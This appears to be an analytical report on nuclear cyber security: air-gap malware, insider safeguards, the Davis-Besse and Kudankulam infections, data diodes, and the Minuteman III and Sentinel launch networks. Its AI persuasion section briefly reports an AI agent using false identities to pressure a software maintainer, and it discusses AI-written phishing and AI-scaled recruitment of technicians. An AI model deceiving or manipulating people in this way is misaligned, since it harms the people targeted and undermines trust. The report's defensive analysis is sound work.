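Agent.btz is one of a small number of programs built to work across air gaps. The Slovak security firm ESET (2021) compared all 17 that it knew of, four of which had come to light in the first half of 2020. All of them attacked Windows computers, used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and were designed for some form of espionage, although ESET notes that at least one also had sabotage functions. More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut or autorun files on the drive, either to infect the first isolated computer or to spread from there.

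ESET divides the programs by how the attacker communicates with them. In the more common type, the attacker first infects an online computer, often by email, and then waits for its user to plug in a drive that will later go to the isolated network. The rarer type involves no online computer and apparently depends on an operator or collaborator on site who prepares the drive and brings the stolen data out. About half of the programs could only send data out. The rest could also receive commands, though most accepted very few.

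Researchers have demonstrated many ways to get data out of an isolated computer without a drive or cable. ESET found no publicly analysed case of an attacker using one, so it advises defenders to deal with USB drives first. That advice is sensible, but the absence of such cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Security companies learn about new malware from the computers that run their products, and an isolated computer sends them no reports. Several of the 17 had run for years before anyone exposed them. ESET knows of three others only from leaked documents and has never had a sample of them.

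ESET's result also depends on its definition. It counted only malware with a hidden offline channel back to the attacker, which spies need but saboteurs may not. The survey would exclude a program that enters on a drive, breaks something and never communicates. It would also exclude Snowden, who used no such malware, and the South Korean breach, where the attackers had a cable connection. The finding that all known cases are espionage is therefore weak evidence of how often states have tried sabotage.

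ESET (2024) reported that the group GoldenJackal had built two separate toolsets for breaching air-gapped systems within five years. The group used one against a South Asian embassy in Belarus, and its attacks on a European government organisation continued until March 2024.

### How nuclear forces guard against insiders

The NSA's rule for administrators resembles a much older one for nuclear weapons. Under the US two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or to certain critical components and codes. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or forbidden.

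The US Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program controls who may perform nuclear duties. Before a commander certifies someone, the program requires a security investigation, a review of medical and personnel records, and an interview. Certification lasts only while the person remains fit. Supervisors, doctors and colleagues must report signs of trouble, such as heavy drinking, debt or a mental health crisis, and the commander can suspend the person the same day. The Energy Department runs a comparable programme for people who work on warheads, with random drug and alcohol tests.

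Specialists without this certification may still have to make repairs. They work under an escort, whose job is to keep them to the agreed task and away from everything else.

| Safeguard | Someone who intends harm | Someone who makes a mistake | Someone an outsider has deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Strong against one person, weak against two who cooperate | Good if the second person really checks | Works only if the second person doubts the story |
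| Reliability screening | Removes many people under pressure, misses a well-hidden motive | Removes people unfit for the work | Little effect, since honest people can be fooled |
| Escorted maintenance | Keeps a visitor away from other equipment | Catches visible slips, such as a cable left behind | Little effect if the visitor's own laptop carries the code |

A properly enforced two-person rule would have made Snowden's copying much harder. A careful second technician with a checklist might have found the South Korean connector. Neither safeguard would have done much to stop Agent.btz, because two colleagues could have watched the drive being plugged in and seen nothing unusual. An escort at Natanz would probably also have seen nothing unusual about the engineer who reportedly brought in Stuxnet. Escorts also cannot see tampering inside a sealed part.

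The two-person rule is stronger when the two people are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider could win over 1 technician in 1,000. If partners are independent, both will be compromised in only 1 pair in a million. If 1 in 10 partners would go along with a compromised colleague, out of friendship, habit or belief in the same false story, the rate rises to about 1 in 10,000.

Real crews are not fully independent. In 2014 the US Air Force found that around 90 missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base, all of whom had passed reliability screening, had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating and not reported it. Honest crews can also fail together. In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and nobody realised the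 mistake for about 36 hours. Several teams had skipped their checks, each apparently trusting that another had done them.

### How persuasive AI has become

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They published the study in June 2026 and have since added a follow-up from September. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

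The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
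|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The row for coached debaters compares them with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use an average over three experiments. When the gap is measured within single experiments, coaching narrowed it from 6.0 points to 4.1 for the debaters. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

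In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years competed with an AI to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and listeners mostly could not tell when a partner's claims were false.

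In the September follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### From a donation to a vetted technician

A technician who helps a foreign power risks prison, whereas the donors risked part of a £1 bonus they had just received. Recruitment also takes longer than the study's typical 14-minute conversation. Yang's *Active Duty Officer Recruited by North Korea, Military Secrets Also Leaked* describes a South Korean army captain who first had contact with a North Korean hacker in March 2020 and, according to investigators, sent his first secrets in November 2021. Two months later he photographed login data to help the hacker enter the military's closed battlefield network, but investigators caught him before anyone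 got in. He had received about 48 million won in Bitcoin.

AI could have written the hacker's messages, but the introduction came from a university classmate and the motive was money. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI only with persuaders who were strangers, and they caution that AI may not keep its advantage over persuaders whom people already know and trust. The case also gives some support to worries about recruitment, because an officer with access to secrets took instructions and payment over the internet. Other insiders have sold secrets by conventional means, including a civilian employee of South Korean military intelligence who did so dozens of times. South Korea's supreme court upheld the employee's 20-year sentence in January 2026 (*20-year prison sentence finalized for Defense Intelligence civilian employee*, The Financial News, 2026).

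AI would let a recruiter approach far more people, but each approach might end in a report to security officers. If, for illustration, 1 technician in 1,000 would agree and 1 in 20 would report the contact, then after 50 approaches the recruiter would have about a 5% chance of a recruit and a 92% chance of at least one report. Approaching more people therefore helps least when the targets know they must report suspicious contacts, as most certified nuclear staff do. It helps more with a contractor's junior employees, who may not recognise an approach or know whom to tell.

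Deception is a more serious concern than recruitment because it requires no disloyalty. The user who moved files to the classified network in 2008 presumably thought it was harmless, and so did the NSA employee who typed in his password, if the memo is accurate. In a 2024 experiment with 101 people, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that 54% of recipients clicked a link in phishing emails that AI had researched and written by itself. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for ordinary spam. The AI models used were much weaker than today's. An AI agent has since used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. That is closer to the situation of maintenance staff than a debate about British policy is.

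Expertise may protect technicians less than hoped. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But knowing about a policy is different from knowing a machine. A technician can test a false claim about a valve or circuit, and has a written procedure that no argument should override.

Procedures also slow the conversation down, and the AI in the experiment lost its advantage when it had to write briefly and slowly. A rule that a maintenance request must arrive as a short form through an official channel, with a call back to a known number, would remove much of that advantage. This is an inference from experiments on political opinions, and nobody appears to have tested it on maintenance crews.

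The two-person rule would need some adjustment. Two technicians who receive the same convincing message from the same supposed engineer are no longer independent checks on the request, and an AI could easily write to both under different names, with matching stories. The second person should confirm the request without relying on what the first was told.

On this evidence, AI already makes deception easier, and probably the early stages of recruitment too. There is no public evidence that it has succeeded in recruiting a certified nuclear technician. An attacker looking for an easier target would probably start with a supplier, such as the firm that provided the South Korean ministry's antivirus software. Its staff are unlikely to have faced anything like nuclear reliability screening, but its software ran on the ministry's computers.

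## Nuclear power plants and one-way links

Civilian plants provide more public evidence about isolation than weapons do, because their regulators publish notices and answer questions from politicians. Malware got into plant networks in Ohio in 2003 and in India in 2019. As far as anyone has established, it did not reach the reactor controls in either case, though the evidence is much stronger for Ohio.

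### Davis-Besse, 2003

On 25 January 2003 a worm called Slammer spread around the world, infecting servers that ran a Microsoft database program. It reached Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant owned by the utility FirstEnergy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American reactors, traced the worm's route in a notice to other operators (NRC 2003). FirstEnergy's firewall blocked the kind of traffic Slammer used, but a consultant who supplied software for one of the company's servers had a dedicated line into the corporate network that bypassed the firewall. The worm infected the consultant's server and spread over that line to the corporate network, then to the plant's. FirstEnergy did not install a firewall between the two networks until after the incident.

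The worm's traffic overloaded the plant network until the computers could no longer communicate. At 4:50 p.m. operators lost the safety parameter display, which combines the readings they would need in an accident, and it stayed down for almost five hours. The plant's main process computer failed 23 minutes later and was out for just over six hours. The NRC found that control and protection functions kept working. HITB's *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003), a repost of the SecurityFocus article that first revealed the incident, adds that the display had an analogue backup that the worm did not affect.

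Microsoft had published a fix 199 days earlier, but the plant's computer engineers didn't know about it. They also hadn't heard about a February 2002 NRC order that warned operators about connections bypassing their firewalls. FirstEnergy's IT staff had dealt with the order without telling the engineers.

The NRC's account depends partly on FirstEnergy's. According to CBS News' *Nuke Plants Get Internet Warning*, the company determined how the worm had got in, and an NRC spokesman said his agency had heard about the infection "through the grapevine". The NRC issued its notice seven months after the event and found no violation of its requirements.

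Nobody knows how much the infection would have mattered in a running plant. Davis-Besse had been offline for almost a year, after workers found a hole in the reactor's steel lid, and the reactor held no fuel. Markey (2003), a member of Congress, warned the NRC's chairman that "future computer worms will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants". He asked whether anyone had analysed the worst case, and whether staff could have switched off the infected server while the reactor was operating. He also questioned the NRC's position that losing the display did not affect safety, given that the industry had introduced such displays after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The display controls nothing, so the NRC was right in a narrow sense. But the NRC conceded in its notice that the loss had burdened the operators, and in an emergency that burden could matter a good deal.

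### Kudankulam, 2019

The malware at Kudankulam, India's largest nuclear plant, was a spying tool, unlike Slammer, which infected Davis-Besse by chance. Pukhraj Singh, a former analyst at an Indian intelligence agency, says he told the government about the intrusion on 3 September 2019. He described it publicly on 28 October. The plant called the reports false, but a day later its owner, the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, confirmed an infection, according to BloombergQuint's *Kudankulam Cyber Attack Did Happen, Says NPCIL A Day After Denial* (2019). POWER's *Malware Discovered at Nuclear Plant in India* (2019) reports that security researchers identified the malware as a version of Dtrack and attributed it to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking unit.

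Everyone involved now agrees that the malware was on the administrative network, but they have not settled how much of that network the attackers controlled. Singh said they had access to the domain controller, the server that controls who can log in to what. The Department of Atomic Energy's *Cyber Attack on KKNPP* (2019), a written answer to parliament, says only that the affected system held administrative data, and does not explain how the malware got in.

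The Department of Atomic Energy's computer security group and India's national computer emergency team, CERT-In, investigated together and concluded that the controls were unaffected. A week later, the department's *Cyber Attack on Kudankulam Nuclear Power Plant* (2019) told parliament that the control system had no connection to the internet, the intranet or the administrative network. Both investigating bodies belong to the government, and the answers give their conclusion without the evidence. The conclusion is still credible, because Singh, the plant's most prominent critic, also placed the intrusion on the office side.

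The plant went further in a press release of 4 November, calling critical systems "air-gapped and impossible to hack", according to Morgan Lewis' *India's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Endures Cyberattack* (2019). The investigation found that this malware had not reached the controls, but that doesn't show they are impossible to hack. Dtrack collects information, and an office network is a good place to do that, so the attackers may never have tried to go further. Afterwards the operator restricted removable media on the administrative networks and blocked known malicious websites.

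### Isolation as a regulation

The NRC already had a one-way rule when Slammer struck. OODA Loop (2003) quotes the agency as requiring safety-related systems to be "isolated or have send-only communication" with other systems. The display at Davis-Besse did not count as safety-related, so the rule did not cover it.

The NRC's 2009 cyber security regulation covers much more. It applies to digital systems for safety, security and emergency response, and to supporting equipment whose failure could harm those functions. It sets a goal, "high assurance" of protection, and lets operators choose the equipment. Guidance from 2010 describes one acceptable design with five levels. The most important safety and security systems are at level 4, the corporate network is at level 1 and the internet is at level 0. Data may flow only outward from level 4 to level 3, and from level 3 to level 2. American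 operators had until the end of 2012 to install one-way devices and to control the use of portable equipment.

The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends much the same arrangement. Under its guidance, operators group equipment into zones and protect each zone according to the harm its failure could cause. The most sensitive zone may send data out over a network but should accept nothing back, not even an acknowledgement. The agency can't enforce this, and each country decides what to require. India's Department of Atomic Energy (2023) says the country's policy is to isolate plant control networks and safety systems from the internet and the local office network.

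Banning acknowledgements causes a practical problem because most network software requires a reply confirming each delivery. With a diode, a device on the plant side has to send that reply in place of the real recipient. If data is lost after that, the office computer can't request it again, so commercial products often send everything more than once.

Slammer shows why a diode's direction matters. An infected machine sent one small packet to each address it tried, and a vulnerable server became infected without answering. The worm could therefore have crossed a diode pointing into the plant but not one pointing out, even though nobody at the plant knew about the consultant's line into the corporate network. This is the outward-pointing diode's main advantage over a firewall at the company's outer edge, which protects the plant only if staff know about every connection behind it. The diode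 still has to be the only link, because a consultant's line straight into the plant network would bypass it just as the line at Davis-Besse bypassed the firewall.

Rules also need inspectors to enforce them. According to NS Energy's summary of a Chatham House study, British inspectors repeatedly flagged weaknesses at Sellafield, a nuclear fuel site, before it pleaded guilty in June 2024 to charges over security gaps between 2019 and 2023. Licensing systems often tolerate risky practices for long periods, according to the study.

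### What a diode leaves open

A diode that only lets data out blocks software fixes as well as attacks, so staff have to carry fixes in by hand, along with several other things. Each fix is then another crossing of the air gap, but a plant that postpones fixes to avoid crossings keeps its known flaws for longer. At Davis-Besse, updating even every three months would have closed the hole that Slammer used.

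| What enters | Usual check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | Supplier's digital signature, trial on a separate machine | Harmful code that someone added before the supplier signed |
| Spare parts | Approved suppliers, acceptance tests | An altered chip that works normally during the test |
| Portable test equipment | Devices kept on site, locked away and scanned before use | Malware that no scanner recognises yet |
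| Engineers' files | Scan at a dedicated station, review by a second engineer | A harmful setting that looks reasonable |

The code that reached Natanz reportedly entered by routes like these, and a diode beside the centrifuges would not have stopped it. The checks still work well against common malware, which is most of what a plant will encounter.

A program like Dtrack can also read any plant data that the diode copies to the office network, and contractors hold even more plant data. In 2026 the ransomware group World Leaks published nearly 19,000 files that mention Kudankulam, apparently stolen from a Reliance server. Reliance is building common facilities for two new reactors there. The Straits Times' *Files relating to India’s largest nuclear power plant Kudankulam exposed* (2026), a Reuters report, lists purported blueprints of ventilation and cooling systems, the floor layout of a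 common control room and the names of approved suppliers. Reuters could not verify that the files were authentic, though Reliance admitted a "partial breach" of its data.

The plant's owner answered that the drawings concern ordinary facilities found in any thermal power station, according to Zee News' *Kudankulam data leak involves no nuclear safety systems, NPCIL clarifies* (2026). Reuters likewise saw nothing that appeared to relate to the reactors' core systems, which come from Russia. Nickolas Roth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, still called the risk serious because an adversary could learn from the files who has access to the project and which systems that access reaches. Both assessments can be right, since an attacker can use a supplier list to choose whose laptop to infect even if the list reveals nothing about how the reactor works.

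AI makes such a leak more useful to an attacker. One analyst spending two minutes on each document would need about 16 working weeks to go through 19,000 of them. A capable model could sort them much faster and match contractors to equipment, though someone would still have to check its conclusions.

### New reactors and new attackers by 2026

Fuming Jiang, who coordinates safety and security at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told NDTV in 2026 that "there has been hacking of nuclear power plants" and that the agency was helping countries to prevent it. He did not list any cases or claim that anyone had hacked a reactor's controls. In the same article, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that plants already use a lot of AI in design, safety and operations. He promised that human experts would check whatever AI does in the agency's own inspections, but that does not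 cover the plants. The article's warning that AI could speed up attacks is the reporter's own.

Small modular reactors will probably change isolation more than anything the agency has announced. Companies plan to build these compact reactors largely in factories and install more of them than conventional reactors. Lusk (2026) explains in *How Hollywood-Style “Break in” Rooms Are Securing the Future of Nuclear*, an article about security work at Idaho National Laboratory, that the designs rely on more automation, smaller crews and more remote access to reduce costs. With smaller crews, each operator has authority over more of the plant, and fewer colleagues are there to notice a mistake or a betrayal. Charlie Nickerson, a specialist at the laboratory, thinks that meeting checklists will not prepare operators for adversaries who study a system and adapt.

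NS Energy reports that, according to the Chatham House study, small reactors can't have a complete air gap because their operators need remote access. That is true, but how isolated a reactor remains depends on the type of access. If engineers only want to monitor it remotely, a data diode that only lets data out is enough. If they also want to adjust it, commands have to come in, and isolation then relies on software settings and passwords. A human attacker or AI agent outside would then not need anyone to carry code into the plant.

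The new designs also have advantages, according to the study, because their engineers can include security from the start, while many older plants predate any cyber security standard. But small reactors are less customized, so a method that works against one may work against others of the same design. The study also predicts that AI will make intrusion tools cheaper and easier to obtain.

The closest thing to a confirmed AI-assisted attack on a nuclear body comes from Taiwan. On 13 August 2026, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said that overseas hackers had attacked government agencies in July with a mix of manual work and AI agents, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*, another Reuters report, in The Straits Times. The ministry said the affected agencies had dealt with the attacks.

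The nuclear claim comes from Dream, an Israeli security company, which said the agents had scanned Taiwan's nuclear safety agency for vulnerabilities. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) repeats a stronger claim from the *Financial Times*, that the attackers "expanded their operations" to the nuclear agency and at least seven energy companies. A scan looks for weaknesses and does not mean that anyone got in. The agency is a regulator, and none of these reports mentions plant controls. Taiwan has confirmed an AI-assisted attack on its government, but no one has publicly confirmed that AI has helped anyone break into a nuclear plant.

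### How far the evidence applies to weapons

The lessons about access apply well to weapons organisations, which also have office networks, contractors with their own servers, and test equipment that technicians plug into sensitive machines. A forgotten line like the one at Davis-Besse could exist in any large organisation whose departments don't communicate.

The one-way rule transfers much less well to nuclear weapons systems. A reactor's protection system can work without data from the office network, so a diode that only lets data out barely hinders it, whereas missile crews and warning centres depend on incoming messages. Diodes could still help with narrower tasks, such as reporting the condition of stored equipment.

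Plant operators who no longer trust their computers can also respond more safely, by shutting the reactor down, although they must keep cooling the fuel. The Chatham House study found "only a small possibility" that a cyber attack would lead to a meltdown or a large release of radiation, because plants have layers of protection and backup cooling. A nuclear force that shut itself down would fail the "always" half of its task, so a blank screen would be more dangerous in a warning centre than it was at Davis-Besse. Officers in the centre might have only minutes to decide whether the cause was a fault or the start of an attack.

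Weapons equipment is harder to obtain than commercial plant controllers, so the fact that a plant's office servers are easy to attack is poor evidence that a launch system would be too. Secrecy makes the comparison harder still. The public learned about the infection at Davis-Besse from a journalist and the one at Kudankulam from an analyst's post, months or weeks after insiders knew. A similar infection in a weapons network could remain classified for decades, so the absence of public cases is weaker evidence of safety for weapons than for power plants.

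## The Minuteman III launch network and its replacement

The Minuteman III, the US land-based nuclear missile, runs on a network that the Air Force calls closed. Officers have shown the network's equipment to reporters, generals have testified about it, and a fault in October 2010 became public within days. The public evidence suggests that the network is hard for an outsider to enter but has been less good at handling problems that start inside it.

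### From the president's order to the silo

The United States deploys 400 single-warhead Minuteman III missiles in silos across five western states. Crews control them from underground launch centres. Borja (2020) explains in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force* that each centre directly controls about ten missiles on average, while a second centre monitors its commands. If one centre fails, another in the same squadron of fifty missiles can take over.

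The missiles constantly report their condition to the centres through thousands of miles of buried cable. In December 2023 the Associated Press, in a report carried by Air Force Times, called this a closed communication loop and pointed out that an intruder would have to dig, among much else, to get at it. The buried cable also complicates testing for the Air Force. Before testing a missile, workers have to dig up the cable and splice it to separate that missile from the others, and after decades of tests the loops contain hundreds of splices.

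The network is not air-gapped. Presidential orders reach the launch centres over several telephone, satellite and radio networks. The silos can also receive launch commands by radio from a command aircraft, in case an attack destroys the centres. While the centres are working, they block this route.

Launch crews work in teams and must confirm that an order is genuine before acting on it. Arming, targeting and launching all require codes, and Borja notes that crews don't hold all the codes for their own missiles. The president's authorisation code reportedly exists only in physical form, so nobody could copy it by hacking a computer. As a further precaution, the missiles are normally aimed at the ocean. Borja quotes a critic who dismissed this as "little more than public relations", because crews can switch to wartime targets remotely and very quickly.

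None of these steps would stop an order that is genuine but mistaken. US policy allows the president to launch before incoming missiles land, which leaves only minutes to judge a warning. According to Borja, the warning satellites detect about 8,000 infrared events a year, and their controllers can attribute only about 200 to missile launches. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip made a command post's screen show Soviet missiles on their way. Crews prepared American missiles for launch before officers noticed that the number of missiles on the screen was changing without any pattern.

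### The official case for its strength

Lieutenant General James Kowalski, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missile force, gave the strongest official assurance about the Minuteman's cybersecurity. His command spent about a year studying possible cyber weaknesses. He told senators that the Minuteman was "an invulnerable system in terms of getting into the actual command and control", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cyber Secure*. He probably said this on 17 April 2013, when he testified at the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Forces and Policies* (2013).

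His claim of invulnerability covers only break-ins to command and control. It doesn't rule out disabling a missile by attacking the equipment around it. Kowalski acknowledged that some supporting systems might be vulnerable and said his command had already acted to close those gaps. The command was also judging its own network, and the study is not public, so outsiders can't check whether the investigators considered a corrupted part or a disloyal technician.

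Other officials were more cautious. Washington Free Beacon's *Securing Command* reports that General Robert Kehler, the head of US Strategic Command, told the same committee that the nuclear systems' age made them less exposed to network attack, but that he was "very concerned" about a possible attack on command and control and on the weapons themselves. Borja reports that, as of 2013, the United States had not fully verified that its nuclear networks could withstand an attack like Stuxnet. In 2017 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was still calling for a yearly test against the most capable attackers.

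Borja is critical of the force's security but offers some support for Kowalski. None of the weaknesses she lists would let an attacker retarget and launch a missile, which she credits to layered security as well as secrecy. She worries that an attacker could start by collecting information about the force, especially with help from an insider, who might not realise they were helping.

### What the 2010 fault shows

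On 23 October 2010 the five launch centres of a squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all fifty of their missiles. The outage lasted nearly 45 minutes, according to the military news service report *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). The centres take turns to communicate, and a spokesman said that one of them "didn't wait to take its turn". Borja attributes this to a single loose circuit card in one centre's computer, which caused the computer to jam the line that all five centres shared.

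The Air Force found no sign of malicious action. It said that backup systems were working and that the airborne launch centre could have carried out a presidential order. Borja points out that this backup also carried a risk, because the ground centres could not block commands arriving by radio while they were cut off. The aircraft therefore preserved the "always" half of the requirement during those 45 minutes, but one of the safeguards behind the "never" half was missing. An attacker would still have needed to produce a launch command that the missiles would accept, and there is no evidence that anyone could.

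The fault is good evidence of how the network behaves once something goes wrong inside it, but because it was an accident, it is not evidence that anyone can enter from outside. The five centres were supposed to back one another up, yet one loose card interrupted communication from all of them. Suppose each centre has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, all five will fail on the same day about once in 10^15 days. If any failure can jam the shared line, the squadron will lose contact about once in 200 days. Real faults of this kind are far rarer, but they come from a network in which one centre's failure can jam the shared line.

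The crews also had no quick way to tell a fault from an attack. Security teams physically inspected all fifty sites, which took several hours. That delay was acceptable on a quiet Saturday, but in a crisis the president might have to decide long before the teams had finished.

In 1998 the Air Force had traced similar communication problems to a loose card in the same type of computer, and investigators had recommended changes to how technicians installed the cards. The official report on the 2010 fault found that the Air Force had never carried out some of these recommendations, which might have prevented or shortened the outage. In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on new software, equipment to detect jamming, and hardware to keep the cards in place.

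The missiles stopped responding, and none moved towards launch. This fits the pattern that disabling a nuclear force is easier than using it without authority. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (Lin, 2021) cites the outage to illustrate the danger of a hostile actor targeting the command system. Such an actor would first have to gain access, but the 2010 outage suggests they might then need to do little to cause a similar failure.

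### Blair's account

*Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (Blair, 2017), first published in the *New York Times* and reprinted by Gulf News, gives a more alarming history of the same force. Bruce Blair was a Princeton researcher and a founder of Global Zero, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. He writes that President Obama was not satisfied with the explanation about the circuit card and told investigators to look for similar weaknesses. Borja confirms that Obama ordered a cyber assessment of the land-based missiles in 2010, code-named Red Domino. Its conclusions remain classified.

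According to Blair, officials involved in the investigation said the silos had internet connections. Hackers could have used these to shut down the missiles' guidance systems, and repairs would have taken days or weeks. He also reports that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon found a weakness that might have let outsiders control a naval radio transmitter in Maine that sent launch orders to submarines. He says this is why submarine crews must now confirm an unexpected order through a second source.

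Both stories rest on officials whom Blair does not name. The Chatham House paper's claim about weaknesses in the silos comes from Blair's article, so it adds no independent support. Blair's statement that the missiles fire as soon as they receive a short stream of code, whoever sends it, needs qualification, because the crews lack some of the necessary codes.

Even so, Blair and Kowalski may both be right. Blair describes a way of disabling missiles that he says officials corrected. Kowalski said that nobody could break into command and control and that his command had closed gaps in supporting systems. The investigators could have found the internet connections after 2010, and the Air Force could have removed them before Kowalski testified. If this conjecture is correct, the missile force, like South Korea's defence ministry and the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, had connections that the people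 responsible for its security did not know about.

### Does old equipment protect itself?

Officials have often said that the nuclear force is safe because it is old, and their favourite example was the eight-inch floppy disk. NDTV reports that the disks helped run the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which sends launch orders to commanders, on a type of IBM computer that dates from 1976. The military stopped using the disks around 2019, according to The Record's *Are America's nuclear systems so old they're un-hackable?*

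One part of the argument is that hardly anyone understands such equipment. Herb Lin, a Stanford researcher who wrote the 2021 essay, told The Record that very few people know how to get at these systems, and that experts currently consider nuclear command and control "mostly robust against a cyber threat". But few defenders understand the equipment either, and the Air Force needs people who can repair it and notice when it behaves oddly.

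Advanced AI weakens the protection that comes from obscurity. A capable model can explain old programming languages and manuals to someone who has never used them. Some of the material is public, since the Minuteman articles by Borja and her colleagues cite engineering documents from the 1970s. The same model could help replace the retired experts of the Air Force, which has far more of the documentation than attackers do. Whether attackers or defenders gain more will depend largely on how well the remaining documents stay secret and on whether the Air Force uses AI to study its own equipment.

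Borja and Ramana, in a 2019 article that was not peer-reviewed, accept that floppy disks are less susceptible to malware because they hold so little data. Borja is more sceptical in a later, peer-reviewed paper. She agrees that a small disk limits the size of malicious code and makes it easier to spot, and that computers don't automatically run programs from a floppy disk as they may from a USB drive. But most malware is small enough to fit, and criminals distributed the first known ransomware on floppy disks in 1989. Small memory is a much better defence against an AI model running inside the network, because a computer from 1976 could not run one. Any AI would have to do its work elsewhere and send in a finished program.

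The best part of the argument is that old systems have few connections, although this has little to do with age. Lin observes that the Pentagon has plugged even new components into old point-to-point wiring, and he concludes that the nuclear command system is safe mainly because it is cut off from other networks. A new computer with no outside connection would be just as well protected, and an old one would lose that protection as soon as someone attached a modern device.

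Borja quotes Pentagon testers who examined other decades-old military networks widely believed to be safe. They found technology updates that were not part of the original design and could give an attacker a way in. Maintenance crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana tried tracking equipment with radio tags and found that the tags created security weaknesses. The crews told the Associated Press that a binder and pen sometimes work better.

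Keeping the Minuteman indefinitely would also carry risks, because old equipment keeps its flaws for longer and wears out. Missiles are meant to be ready all the time, so taking one out of service needs approval, and planners may have to give its target to another missile. They usually arrange such changes about 45 days ahead. Borja and Ramana argue that known flaws will therefore probably last much longer in these weapons than in computers that owners can update at any time. Silos also lose power, and 60-year-old mechanical parts often break. Dunnmon quotes Admiral Cecil Haney, a former head of Strategic Command, as saying that the ageing command system still did its job but "risk to mission success is increasing".

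### What Sentinel changes

The LGM-35A Sentinel, which Northrop Grumman is developing, will replace the Minuteman III along with its launch centres and much of the equipment around them. The Air Force expects to use it until 2075. According to the Associated Press, the biggest change is that it will connect everyone who operates, guards, maintains and supports the missiles. It should also be easier for technicians to upgrade.

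Colonel Charles Clegg, then the programme manager, said Sentinel would still run on a closed network, with "additional security measures at the boundary and inside the network". The measures inside may be the most valuable improvement, because a guarded boundary does little about code that arrives in a supplier's update or on a technician's laptop, as at Natanz. Defences inside the network give the Air Force a second chance to catch that code.

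More software also means more updates, and each update must cross the air gap. If Sentinel needed three times as many crossings as the Minuteman, and each was equally likely to carry something harmful, the internal defences would have to stop two out of three harmful crossings to keep the overall risk the same. No public figures exist for either number.

It is also unclear how closed the new network will be. Haney told Congress in 2014 that the military was moving from direct wired links to "a networked IP-based national C3 architecture", a command system using the same basic technology as the internet. Werner Dahm, who chaired the Air Force's scientific advisory board, expected new nuclear systems to have "some level of connectivity to the rest of the warfighting system". Lin quotes both statements. They are compatible with Clegg's if the launch network stays separate and exchanges only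 a few kinds of message with the networks around it, but that separation would then depend partly on software settings.

New parts can introduce errors even without an attacker. When the Air Force developed replacement guidance computers for the Minuteman III, they guided the missile inaccurately in tests, and engineers eventually found rounding errors in the software. Secrecy makes the system harder to attack, but it can also make it harder to build correctly. Borja and Ramana think the specification was probably incomplete. They explain that large teams include people without clearance for secret data, who have to work from descriptions that leave things out.

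Modern weapons also tend to use more commercial parts, which come from many countries and need frequent updates. Auditors have raised related concerns about suppliers to the warhead complex. Such problems are cheapest to deal with now, while Sentinel is still in development. Borja cites a 2012 survey of safety-critical systems, which found that designers introduced most errors early and testers discovered them late, when they cost more to fix. AI tools that find flaws in code could help Northrop Grumman at this stage, if it can run them without exposing the code to outsiders.

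### Where the programme stands

Sentinel is late and over budget. After its costs exceeded a legal limit in 2024, the Pentagon withdrew its approval for full development (Milestone B) and ordered a restructuring. Military Times (2026) reports an estimated cost of at least $141 billion, compared with the $96 billion the Associated Press reported in 2023. In a February 2026 review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, put the first test flight in March 2028, about four years later than planned.

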